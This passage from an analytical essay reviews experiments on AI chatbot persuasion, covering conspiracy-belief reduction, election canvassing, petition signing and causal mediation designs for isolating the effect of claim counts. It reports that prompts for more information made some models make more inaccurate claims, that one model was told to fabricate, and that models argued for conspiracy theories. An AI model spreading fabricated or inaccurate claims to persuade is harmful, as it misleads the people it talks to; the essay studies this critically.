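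The 7.2-point loss therefore combines the effects of removing specific facts, sources and reasoning with the effects of adding stories and appeals to feeling. Some of the loss may come from the additions. About 24% of the No Facts participants who explained their reaction complained that the AI had strayed off topic or engaged only superficially, compared with 4% in the other conditions. A chatbot that answers a question about steel beams with a thought about grieving families may be less persuasive both because it makes fewer claims and because it seems evasive.

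The removal was also incomplete. GPT-4 still made about seven claims per conversation, and some of its metaphors contained arguments. For example, it asked one participant, who believed that an ancient group secretly controls society, to think how hard it is for even a few friends to keep a secret. This is a reason to doubt the theory, and the participant's rating fell from 75 to 50. If such reasoning helped, a stricter ban would have reduced persuasion more.

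Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt removed "a bundle of co-occurring features". They describe factual argument as a necessary and central mechanism, but suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it.

### What can removing an ingredient establish?

Suppose that one well-chosen rebuttal lowers belief by 7 points, however many other claims surround it, and that the rest of the conversation lowers it by another 4. The Baseline, Just-the-Facts and Concise conversations would all include the rebuttal and lower belief by 11 points, while the No Facts conversations would lack it and lower belief by 4. These figures are close to the actual results, even though claims beyond the first would have no effect in this example.

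An experiment that removes a bundle shows that something in the bundle matters when everything else stays in place, or that whatever replaced the bundle did harm. The experiment compares conversations with and without the bundle, whereas the information density hypothesis is about how much more a conversation persuades with 25 claims than with 15, when both conversations have the bundle.

Removing an ingredient can also fail to reveal that it matters. If either good evidence or a respected source is enough to persuade someone, removing just one has no effect, because the other still persuades them. Costello and colleagues note that they didn't manipulate features in combination, so their null results show that certain features aren't necessary for a large effect, but not that those features do nothing.

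### Removing some of the claims

The Concise condition comes closer to testing whether the number of claims matters. GPT-4 wrote 52% fewer words and made 32% fewer claims than at Baseline, and belief fell by an estimated 2.7 points more.

The experiment could reliably detect only large differences. A condition like Concise had to truly differ from Baseline by about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the Baseline effect, to have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The experiment could therefore miss a loss of several points. For instance, when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, the interval ran from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5.

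For Concise, the interval is more informative than the power calculation because the estimate happened to be positive. A loss of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely, which works out to a loss of up to 0.18 points for each of the 8.5 missing claims. At that rate, the 26 claims in a Baseline conversation would account for 4.6 points, more than 40% of the fall in belief. The null result is therefore compatible with a sizeable effect of the number of claims.

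The Concise result fits less well with the idea that No Facts failed because it contained too few claims. No Facts conversations had 19 fewer claims than Baseline, so their 7.2-point loss would work out to 0.38 points per claim. Concise should then have lost 3.2 points, or 2.2 points if each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. Both predictions lie outside the Concise interval. But the size of the No Facts loss is uncertain. If it was only 3 points, the predicted loss for Concise would be 1.3 points, which would fit the result.

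Concise also changed more than the number of claims. Its first messages scored 1.12 standard deviations lower than Baseline on Rapport / Common Ground and 0.35 lower on Facts & Evidence, and its claim rate was about 40% higher. The shorter messages may have been easier to follow, and if that made them more persuasive, it could have hidden a loss from the missing claims. The constrained AI in the contest with debaters did become less persuasive, but its number of claims fell by a far larger share, and it also replied slowly.

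The comparison between Concise and No Facts is more useful for ruling out length as the reason No Facts worked less well. The No Facts conversations had 829 words and the Concise ones had 588, yet belief fell by about 10 points more after the Concise ones.

Just-the-Facts tests the opposite change, with seven more claims than Baseline. If each claim lowered belief by 0.38 points, belief should have fallen by 2.7 points more than in Baseline. The estimated difference was 0.6 points, but the interval extends to 4.9, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

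In the second experiment, one group read a single message from GPT-5.2 with about 19 claims, while the Baseline group had a three-round conversation with about 43. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the single message and by 14.6 after the conversation. The adjusted difference was 2.8 points (95% credible interval −0.1 to 5.7), or about 0.12 points for each of the 24 extra claims. Even that figure attributes the whole difference to the claims, although a conversation also adds other things, such as the chance to raise an objection and get an answer.

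The conditions suggest that adding claims has diminishing returns, if the number of claims matters at all. Conversations with a fair amount of evidence are much more persuasive than those with almost none. Adding more claims to a conversation that already has about 18 makes little detectable difference in these experiments.

### Which kinds of claims went with belief change?

Costello and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract more than 58,000 claims from the two experiments and another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort them into six types. In the first experiment, 48% of the claims at Baseline (12.5 per conversation) were specific empirical claims, meaning concrete statements about events, records or physical evidence. Under No Facts, 10% were (0.7 per conversation). About half of the remaining No Facts claims were minimal, such as definitions and background details that do little to settle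 whether a theory is true.

The researchers then estimated how the number of claims of each type related to the fall in belief across 1,963 conversations, adjusting for initial belief, the experiment and the topic of the theory.

| Type of claim | Example | Extra fall in belief per claim (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific empirical | The Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge | −0.003 (−0.10 to 0.09) |
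| Inferential or logical | Thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for 50 years | 0.27 (−0.06 to 0.60) |
| About how to judge evidence | A motive is not evidence | −0.28 (−0.88 to 0.32) |
| Moral or political | Allowing such an attack would be a terrible crime | −0.82 (−1.28 to −0.36) |
| Minimal | Parkland Hospital treated both Kennedy and Oswald | 0.13 (−0.07 to 0.32) |
| General or vague | Governments sometimes produce confusing paperwork | 0.09 (−0.15 to 0.34) |

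Specific empirical claims are the type that best fits the idea of information density, but conversations with more of them did not show more belief change. At the upper end of the interval in the table, the 12.5 specific empirical claims in an average Baseline conversation would account for about 1.1 points. Dividing the 7.2-point difference between No Facts and Baseline by the difference in specific empirical claims gives about 0.6 points per claim, more than six times the interval's upper limit. This suggests that the No Facts prompt worked largely through something other than the number of specific facts.

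However, nobody randomised the number of claims in a conversation. Conversations had a fixed length of either three rounds or a single message, so engaged participants couldn't collect more claims by staying longer, as they could in the UK experiments. But in a three-round conversation, a stubborn participant who keeps asking for proof may get more facts and change her mind less, which would make facts look less effective than they are. Errors in counting claims would also push the estimate towards zero. The result is evidence against each additional fact having a strong and steady effect, but it can't show that facts have no effect.

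The negative figure for moral and political claims has a similar problem. GPT-4 may appeal to democracy and justice when a participant's theory is partly true and there is little evidence against it. Belief in such a theory would be hard to reduce with any kind of argument.

### Five paths from the prompt to belief

To find out which strategies explained the effects of the prompts, Costello and colleagues fitted a path model, a set of regressions that estimates several indirect effects at once. The model used data from 658 participants in the Baseline, Just-the-Facts, Concise and No Facts conditions and treated the five strategy scores as mediators.

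The product method calculates each indirect path by multiplying the shift in a score under the No Facts prompt by the change in belief per standard deviation of that score among people with the same prompt and the same other scores.

| Score | Shift under No Facts | Fall in belief per standard deviation | Indirect path, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts & Evidence | −2.28 | 4.85 (2.29 to 7.25) | −11.07 |
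| Sources & Experts | −0.97 | 3.24 (1.39 to 5.20) | −3.14 |
| Rapport / Common Ground | +0.16 | −0.11 (−2.19 to 1.86) | −0.02 |
| Harms & Empathy | +0.38 | −0.83 (−2.61 to 0.92) | −0.31 |
| Stories / Metaphors / Examples | +1.30 | −1.09 (−2.85 to 0.78) | −1.42 |
| All five | | | −15.96 |
| Direct effect | | | +7.86 |
| Total effect | | | −8.10 |

Negative numbers in the last column mean No Facts lowered belief less than Baseline did. The shifts differ somewhat from those given earlier because the path model calculates and standardises the scores on a different set of conversations. The total is −8.1 instead of −7.2 because the model leaves out some participants.

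Facts & Evidence accounts for 69% of the summed indirect paths (11.07 of 15.96). Costello and colleagues warn that these shares are not proportions mediated, so factual argument can't be said to explain 69% of the difference between No Facts and Baseline. That difference is 8.1 points, about half the sum of the indirect paths, and the Facts & Evidence path alone is 137% of it.

The Facts & Evidence score also doesn't measure information density. It depends mostly on how heavily a message relies on offering alternative explanations, pointing out logical flaws and citing conflicting evidence, and a message can do all of that with few checkable statements. Among Baseline conversations, first messages with more claims tended to score lower on Facts & Evidence (a correlation of −0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.19), possibly because developing a rebuttal leaves less room for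 listing facts. The path model doesn't include the number of claims, so even if it were entirely correct, it would be evidence for the effect of rebuttal rather than the number of claims.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The indirect paths can be interpreted as causal only if sequential ignorability holds. This requires the strategy scores to be as good as randomly assigned among people with the same prompt and initial belief.

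Using only the first message rules out the feedback that made Beth's and Carol's claim counts misleading. GPT-4 wrote that message before the participant could reply, so her behaviour during the chat can't have affected the score.

But the first message replied to what the participant had already written about her theory, and that text could affect both the score and the outcome. In the conditions that allowed evidence, across both experiments, belief fell by an average of 20.6 points among people who thought the moon landing was a hoax. It rose by an average of 0.6 points among the 17 people with theories about MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments. A chatbot can probably make a much stronger case against the moon-landing theory than against theories about MKUltra. The path model adjusts for how strongly participants believed their theory, but not for the theory's content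 or plausibility.

The plausibility of the theory matters most when the AI is allowed to argue with evidence. Among people whose theory was false or mostly false, according to another language model, belief fell by 13.4 points at Baseline, compared with 11.0 in the full sample. Under No Facts it fell by 2.9 points, compared with 3.8. This pattern is more likely to mean that the evidence against false theories was better than that those theories were simply easier to give up. A four-level rating of the message wouldn't fully capture that difference in evidence. If GPT-4o also gave those messages higher scores, the mediation model would overestimate how much an extra standard deviation of rebuttal would reduce belief among everyone else.

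Adding the theory's topic and plausibility to the regressions would reduce this problem. It wouldn't introduce post-treatment bias, because participants described their theories before they saw anything that differed between these four conditions. But it wouldn't account for the relationships between the strategies. GPT-4 probably told more stories because it couldn't use evidence, and if one strategy affects another, the mediation model can't cleanly separate their effects.

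### Why do the parts add up to twice the whole?

The five indirect paths sum to −16.0 points, but the total effect is only −8.1, which leaves a direct effect of +7.9 points. Taken literally, the direct effect means that if the strategy scores had stayed at their Baseline levels, the No Facts prompt would have lowered belief by 7.9 points more than the Baseline prompt did.

A chatbot instructed not to argue might provoke less resistance in ways that none of the five scores measures. But this effect would have to be almost as large as the whole Baseline effect, and nothing in the No Facts conversations suggests an advantage that large. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 15.9.

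Poor overlap is a more likely explanation. The indirect path through Facts & Evidence depends on how persuasive messages would be if they contained as little rebuttal as the No Facts messages but otherwise resembled Baseline messages. Hardly any such messages exist. The published standard errors imply that scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 within each condition, and the two conditions' averages differ by 1.90, or about three standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, we would expect fewer than one of the 309 Baseline messages to score as low as the average No Facts message.

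The model therefore estimates the effect of rebuttal from small differences among messages with the same prompt, most of which contain plenty of rebuttal, and extrapolates to messages with almost none. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the path is largely an extrapolation. The result looks unrealistic. Baseline conversations reduced belief by about 11 points, so a loss of 16 points from that effect would mean that No Facts conversations strengthened belief by about 5 points. They actually weakened it by nearly 4, and the model has to attribute the difference to a direct effect.

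If the other four paths are right and the true direct effect is zero, each standard deviation of Facts & Evidence would add about 1.4 points instead of 4.85, and its indirect path would be −3.2 points instead of −11.1. The slope's confidence interval lies above 1.4, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The slope could be steeper among messages with a lot of rebuttal than among those with little, or confounding could have inflated it. Either would produce a direct effect in the opposite direction to the indirect path, because the regression's direct and indirect effects must add up to the total effect.

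Costello and colleagues also fitted a model that allows curved relationships, and again found that more Facts & Evidence was associated with larger falls in belief. But that model doesn't adjust for the prompt, so it mixes differences between the conditions with differences within them. The fitted curve therefore describes the pattern across all conversations, without showing that a Baseline message stripped of its rebuttals would reduce belief by the amount the curve predicts.

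The randomised contrast doesn't have any of these problems. Telling the chatbot to avoid facts and reasoning made it about 7 points less persuasive, and that estimate doesn't depend on the path model's explanation of how the effect occurred.

### Canvassers without facts

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence probably affects whether people believe it. Voters choosing a candidate also care about values, party and personality. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) removed facts from conversations about two national elections in 2025.

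In Canada, researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, the candidates were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. The researchers also randomised whether participants talked to an ordinary persuasive AI or one instructed to avoid facts and evidence. Poland had two further versions, one whose arguments weren't personalised and one whose arguments weren't specific. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

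Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who also worked on the election experiments, write in *Just the Facts* that preventing the AI from making factual claims "dramatically reduced" its persuasiveness in both countries. Lin and colleagues measured vote choice by asking how people would vote if the election were held that day, and those results are more mixed.

| AI argued for | Increase in share choosing that candidate (95% confidence interval) | Did avoiding facts change the effect? |
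|---|---|---|
| Carney | 8.4 points (5.1 to 11.8) | no significant difference |
| Poilievre | 9.8 points (6.7 to 12.9) | 6.9 points weaker (2.9 to 11.0) |
| Trzaskowski | 9.5 points (4.5 to 14.4) | no significant difference |
| Nawrocki | 6.3 points (2.2 to 10.3) | no significant difference |

The increases compare people whose AI argued for the candidate with people whose AI argued for the rival, so they are probably larger than the effect of either AI compared with a neutral chat. Among just the people whose AI argued for Poilievre, the share who would vote for him also rose less without facts, by 2.5 points compared with 7.2 points after an ordinary conversation.

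Facts may still have made a difference in the three cases with non-significant results. Vote choice is a less sensitive measure than a scale from 0 to 100 because it changes only when someone switches, so it misses a voter who moves from strongly to mildly opposing a candidate. But the results are a reason not to assume that removing facts has the same effect on every outcome or for every candidate.

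Lin and colleagues also examined the AI's strategies and concluded that it persuaded with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. As in the conspiracy experiments, an AI told to avoid facts and evidence must fill its messages with something else, so the comparison again reflects both the removal and the replacement. The AI arguing for Poilievre may have needed a few good facts about his policies or a great many, but the prompt would have removed them in either case.

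## Does it matter whether the claims are true, relevant or well argued?

Information density is a count of claims, so it gives a false claim the same weight as a true one, and a decisive rebuttal the same weight as a passing detail. If a few good facts persuade as well as many ordinary ones, the count leaves out what matters most about the claims. Whether equal weighting is a problem depends on why more claims would persuade people.

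In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised version of their paper on the contest with debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) list three possible reasons and acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between them.

### Three ways a larger number could work

Claims may simply accumulate. A participant treats each one as a small piece of evidence, and her opinion moves a little every time.

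Making more claims could also raise the chance that one of them addresses what the listener cares about. A nurse may care only about how a policy affects hospital staffing, and a chatbot that makes 20 claims is more likely to mention staffing than one that makes three. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of addressing her concern, the chance that at least one of n claims does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41% for 5 claims, 72% for 12, 93% for 25 and 98% for 37.

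Or she may treat the number of facts as a cue, taking a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the facts themselves. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes how people might acquire this habit. If the strong messages they meet are usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones, they may learn the rule that length implies strength.

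| Explanation | False claims | Weak or irrelevant claims | Further claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | persuade if she believes them | add little, or do harm if she notices the weakness | keep adding, unless they repeat earlier points |
| Matching | persuade if she believes them | add nothing unless they happen to suit her | add less and less once a match is likely |
| Cue | persuade if she doesn't examine them | persuade if she doesn't examine them | add little once the case already looks strong |

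A false claim can work as well as a true one under all three explanations, because participants can only judge whether a claim sounds plausible and fits what they know. Evidence that accuracy makes no difference would therefore not tell us which explanation is right, and evidence about quality is more useful.

The 2025 experiments give some evidence against matching. If finding the right argument were the main difficulty, giving the model information about the participant should help a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added only 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising the conversation added more than 1 point. The prompt to draw out the participant's views before arguing did worse than the plain prompt. But the models may have used this information badly, and even a model without it can infer a good deal from what the participant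 types.

### More persuasive and less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. On a sample of messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The information prompt made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the shares were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. Changes to the models themselves had less consistent results:

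| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

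The middle two rows are for the open-source models that the researchers trained themselves. In the top two rows, persuasion rose as accuracy fell. The falsehoods could have caused the gain, perhaps because an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. They could also be a by-product, if a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of true ones and makes some up.

The fabrication condition in the last row was meant to separate these possibilities. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The model was not significantly more persuasive when told to fabricate (p = .157), which they interpret as some evidence that the falsehoods are a by-product.

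But the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. Suppose that 75% of claims were accurate under the ordinary information prompt, that fabrication lowered this to 72.5%, and that claims account for the whole of a 10-point effect. If false claims persuade nobody, the drop in accuracy reduces the effect by a thirtieth, or 0.33 points. If they are twice as persuasive as true claims, it adds 0.2 points. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 0.3, so the result is compatible with both possibilities. An experiment in which the model fabricated half its claims would be far more informative.

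Extra training on persuasive conversations changed accuracy by nearly twice as much, in the opposite direction, but this comparison has the same weakness. If false claims persuaded nobody, the training should have raised a 10-point persuasive effect by about 0.65 points, which is just inside the interval implied by the p-value for the training's effect. The training could also have changed the model's style.

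### What regressions on accuracy can show

Hackenburg and colleagues also used the natural variation in accuracy across all their conditions. Their regression can be written as:

Average opinion change = α + β × total claims + γ × inaccurate claims

In none of the three experiments did they find a significant positive γ. It would be easy to read this as showing that false claims have no effect, but that isn't what γ measures. Since the total is the sum of accurate and inaccurate claims, the same equation is:

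Average opinion change = α + β × accurate claims + (β + γ) × inaccurate claims

γ is the effect of a false claim minus the effect of a true one. If it is zero, false claims persuade as well as true ones. The lack of a significant positive γ is evidence that false claims don't persuade much better, but they could still persuade less well.

The estimate is also fragile, because accurate and inaccurate claims rise together. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 25 claims, roughly 16 accurate and 9 inaccurate. If it made ten with the other prompts, about 8 were accurate and 2 inaccurate. The information prompt therefore added about as many false claims as true ones, so we can't tell which kind persuaded people by comparing the prompts. To separate their effects, the regression has to rely on conditions with unusually high or low accuracy, and those often involve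 a different model or different training. Nobody randomised accuracy, so γ includes the effects of anything else that makes a model both inaccurate and persuasive.

In the contest with debaters, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² = 0.75 against 0.89). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion therefore depends on how many claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are accurate. The result gives this some support, because if only true claims persuaded people, counting only those should improve the prediction. But the comparison rests on 13 conditions, and the count of accurate claims contains more errors because the program has to assess each claim's accuracy as well as find it. False claims also take up as many words as true ones. If long messages persuade for some other reason, the total would predict persuasion better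 than the accurate count even if false claims influenced nobody.

The evidence about what participants noticed is more convincing. They rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and this rating was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If people can't tell which claims are false, those claims are probably not much less persuasive than true ones. But these were mostly claims about UK policy, where few people know the relevant statistics, and people would more easily spot a false claim about their own street.

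### When the truth limits what an AI can argue

Accuracy can still matter a great deal when the facts contradict the position being argued. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for conspiracy theories. The models raised belief in the theories, but instructing them to provide only accurate information made them much less effective.

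This doesn't contradict the result of the fabrication condition. Someone arguing for a new tram line can find plenty of true statements, so replacing a few with made-up ones changes little. Few true statements support the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, so an instruction to be accurate probably reduces the number of relevant claims as well as the share that are false. The conspiracy result is therefore good evidence that a truthfulness rule can limit persuasion, but not that participants respond to truth itself.

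### Quality as a hidden confounder

The information prompt in the 2025 experiments told models to present "lots of high-quality facts", so it asked for both quantity and quality. A model that follows it may choose more relevant evidence, order its points better and explain more clearly why they support its conclusion.

Argument quality is then a post-treatment confounder, like message length, and comparing prompts wrongly attributes its effect to the claims. Adding the number of inaccurate claims to the regression wouldn't correct this, because an accurate claim can still be a poor argument. For example, "Trams run on rails" is accurate but isn't a reason to build a tram line.

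Psychologists have randomised the number and quality of arguments separately. The best-known experiment is *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality* by Petty and Cacioppo (1984). Students read a proposal to make everyone pass a comprehensive exam before graduating, supported by three or nine arguments that were either strong or weak. One strong argument, quoted in *Top 10 reasons*, was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. A weak one was that requiring only graduate students to take the exam was like racial discrimination.

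Petty and Cacioppo also varied how much the proposal mattered to the students by telling some that the exam would start the following year and others that it would start in ten years, long after they would have left. A Japanese summary, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), explains that pretests had matched the strong and weak arguments on features such as how hard they were to understand. After reading the arguments, students rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

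| Effect of nine arguments instead of three | Exam starts in ten years | Exam starts next year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | more persuasive | more persuasive |
| Weak arguments | more persuasive | less persuasive |

When the exam wouldn't affect them, students responded to the number of arguments and not their quality, as the cue explanation predicts. When it would affect them, quality mattered, and adding weak arguments made the case less persuasive. This second result fits the accumulation explanation better, in which each argument counts for or against the proposal according to its merits.

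The result also raises a problem for the idea of an effect per claim. The notation of mediation analysis assumes that any six claims have the same effect as any other six, but Petty and Cacioppo's experiment suggests that this is wrong for readers who care about the issue. Removing ten claims from a conversation could make it less persuasive, or more persuasive if they were the worst ten. A number such as 0.30 points per claim is at best an average over the claims the models happened to make.

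### How far do the older experiments carry over?

Randomising the number of arguments doesn't completely separate its effect from that of length, because nine arguments usually take up more space than three. Wood and colleagues cite Petty and Cacioppo's result as support for the idea that people take length as a sign of strength. The number of arguments can also differ from the number of checkable claims. A single argument about a tram line may contain several checkable claims, whereas the comparison with racial discrimination can't be checked against facts.

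*Top 10 reasons* points out that the "weak" arguments in this line of research were specious, rather than mildly strong. Most of a modern chatbot's claims probably fall between strong and specious.

Other experiments agree only in part. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) had already found that argument quality mattered mainly when the topic was personally relevant. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after two. That fits the results for strong arguments, but it means that more arguments can persuade people who are paying attention as well as those looking for a shortcut.

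A later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, again compared nine arguments with three, and made the topic matter to some students by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The arguments were of moderate quality, and neither their number nor the students' involvement had a significant main effect. If strong arguments help and weak ones harm, mediocre ones might well do neither, but the experiment may also have missed a real effect. Pozharliev (2025) still gives both explanations for the effect of number in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, a paper on companies' social media posts. People may have more to consider, or they may follow a rule that more is better.

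To apply this to AI, we would need to know whether participants weigh a chatbot's claims or merely notice how many there are. Participants are paid and a computer assigns them an issue, which suggests that many don't care much about it. But they also spend several minutes writing replies, which takes more engagement than reading a page about an exam.

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model holds that opinions people form by weighing arguments last longer than those they form from cues. It would therefore predict that if the AI's long, fast messages worked mainly as a cue, the AI's effect would fade faster than the human persuaders'. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). About 14%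 of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'.

This doesn't support the cue explanation, but it's a weak test. The human persuaders could have kept between none and about a quarter of their effect, so the two rates of decay may be the same or differ in either direction. Participants may also have used the number of claims as a cue with human persuaders.

### Facts that change minds but not behaviour

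The relevance of a claim depends on what the persuader wants the listener to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to talk to a chatbot about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Afterwards, participants could sign the petition with their own name and email address, and had chances to direct money to the organisation behind it. The researchers also measured participants' support for the petition on a seven-point scale.

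The study used a version of the information prompt, which told the model to give facts and evidence about the issue. In the first experiment, the researchers compared it with prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. In the second, they compared it with seven strategies chosen to get people to act, such as helping them plan when and how they would sign.

| Effect compared with a neutral chat | Issue information | Other prompts |
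|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment | +0.20 standard deviations | +0.07 standard deviations |
| Signing, first experiment | +12 points | +13 points |
| Signing, second experiment | +16 points | +20 points |

Issue information was clearly better at changing attitudes, but no better at getting people to sign. In the second experiment, it ranked last of the eight strategies on signing, at 16.2 points. The best strategy, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the others. Issue information had no advantage on the donation outcomes either.

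Although the prompt to use facts came last in the second experiment, its conversations still made people far more likely to sign than a neutral chat did, so the ranking doesn't show that facts put people off. The other prompts in that experiment were designed specifically to get people to sign. The first experiment is the fairer comparison, and the prompts did about equally well in it. These results also don't directly measure the effect of the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues rely on the 2025 experiments for evidence that the prompt greatly increases that number.

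Participants also reported how much they had learned. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the average answer had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition and −0.15 with the effect on signing it. In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.16. The strategies differed much less in their effects on signing than on attitudes, so noise could hide a modest relationship between learning and signing, but probably not one as strong as the relationship between learning and attitudes.

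Exploratory analyses suggest a reason. The chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Someone who already wants to end the suffering of farm animals doesn't need more facts about it, but may need to hear that a signature would achieve something, or just to be asked to sign.

The second experiment therefore included a different kind of information, concrete evidence of how individual actions lead to results. It got more people to sign than issue information did, though the difference may be due to chance. Both kinds consist largely of checkable claims, so counting those claims would not distinguish the two.

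In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of information to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence. An AI instructed to use facts can therefore have a large effect on behaviour. But every AI conversation used the same prompt, so the experiment can't show that the facts were responsible, and participants' ratings suggest that other things also contributed. The AI's biggest advantage over the fundraisers was in helping people form a concrete plan to donate (15.0 points on a 100-point scale). Its advantage in explaining what a donation would achieve was 10.3 points.

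## What experiment could isolate the effect of the number of claims?

The AI experiments described so far changed the number of claims by changing a prompt, a model or a persuader, which also changed other things. A researcher could instead assign the number of claims at random. This would measure how much extra claims move opinion, but not what share of the information prompt's effect works through them, even if she randomised the prompt as well.

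### Why randomising both is not enough

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) analyses the parallel design, which randomly splits participants between two experiments. With chatbots, one experiment would randomise only the prompt and let the number of claims vary. The other would randomise the prompt and hold each conversation to a randomly chosen number of claims, such as 3 or 12.

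A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. In the free experiment, every conversation under the information prompt contains 12 claims, while under the plain prompt half contain 3 and half contain 12. Under the information prompt, half the participants respond strongly to extra claims and the other half don't respond at all.

| Average final rating | 3 claims | 12 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, everyone | 50 | 52 |
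| Information prompt, responsive people | 51 | 55 |
| Information prompt, unresponsive people | 51 | 51 |
| Information prompt, everyone | 51 | 53 |

In the free experiment, the average rating is 53 under the information prompt and 51 under the plain prompt, so the total effect is 2 points. How much of it runs through the claims depends on who would meet only 3 claims under the plain prompt:

- If the responsive people would, the information prompt gives extra claims to exactly the people they persuade. Half the participants gain 4 points, and the natural indirect effect, NIE(1), is 2 points.
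- If the unresponsive people would, the extra claims go to people they don't persuade, and the responsive people would have met 12 claims anyway. The natural indirect effect is zero.

Both versions produce the same data in both experiments. The researcher never observes how many claims a person in the information group would have seen under the plain prompt, and she can't learn it by fixing the number for other people.

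Imai and colleagues show that she can recover the natural indirect effect if she assumes, as Robins did, that the prompt and the claims don't interact for any individual:

Y(1, m) − Y(1, m′) = Y(0, m) − Y(0, m′)

She can then estimate the direct effect in the fixed experiment and subtract it from the total effect in the free one. In the invented case this gives 2 − 1 = 1 point, which is wrong in both versions. Nine extra claims add an average of 2 points under either prompt, so a test for an average interaction would not detect one. But the assumption must hold for each person, and here it fails for everyone. Imai and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the subtraction yields 0 but the true indirect effect is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

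They suggest running the design separately within groups of people whose characteristics predict the interaction. For chatbots, researchers might form these groups by asking people how much they value evidence, provided they ask before the conversation and the answers separate responsive people from the rest.

### What the fixed experiment does tell us

Many practical questions don't require the natural indirect effect. The fixed experiment estimates the average of Y(t, m) for every combination of prompt and number of claims that it includes. These averages give the effect of 12 claims instead of 3 under a given prompt, and the controlled direct effect of the prompt at a given number of claims. Neither estimate requires the assumption of sequential ignorability, because the experiment randomises both variables.

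*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes a similar design that gives some participants information about a possible mediator and withholds it from others. With chatbots, participants would talk to a model under either prompt. For some of them, the model could make any number of claims, and for the others, a program would limit it to five. If the information prompt's advantage is 3 points without the limit and 1 point with it, the limit removes 2 points of that advantage.

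Those 2 points combine any indirect effect with any interaction between the prompt and the claims. In the invented case above, fixing the number at 12 removes 1 point of the total effect of 2. That point could be an indirect effect of 2 plus an interaction of −1, or an indirect effect of 0 plus an interaction of 1. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their design alone can't identify indirect effects, but they also count interactions as part of a causal mechanism. A regulator who wants to know what a five-claim limit would achieve doesn't need to separate the indirect effect from the interaction.

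The experiment that fixes the number of claims is evidence about ordinary conversations only if it doesn't matter how that number came about, as the notation assumes. This assumption is easier to satisfy with chatbots than in many other settings because participants see only the finished text. The program still has to avoid leaving traces, such as a message that promises four reasons and gives two.

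### Two conversations, or one message for two people

In Imai and colleagues' crossover design, each person talks to a model under both prompts, rather than only one as in the parallel design. For example, Anna first talks to a model under the plain prompt, and it makes six claims. She then talks to a model under the information prompt, while a program keeps the number of claims at six. Her second rating substitutes for the missing Y(1, M(0)).

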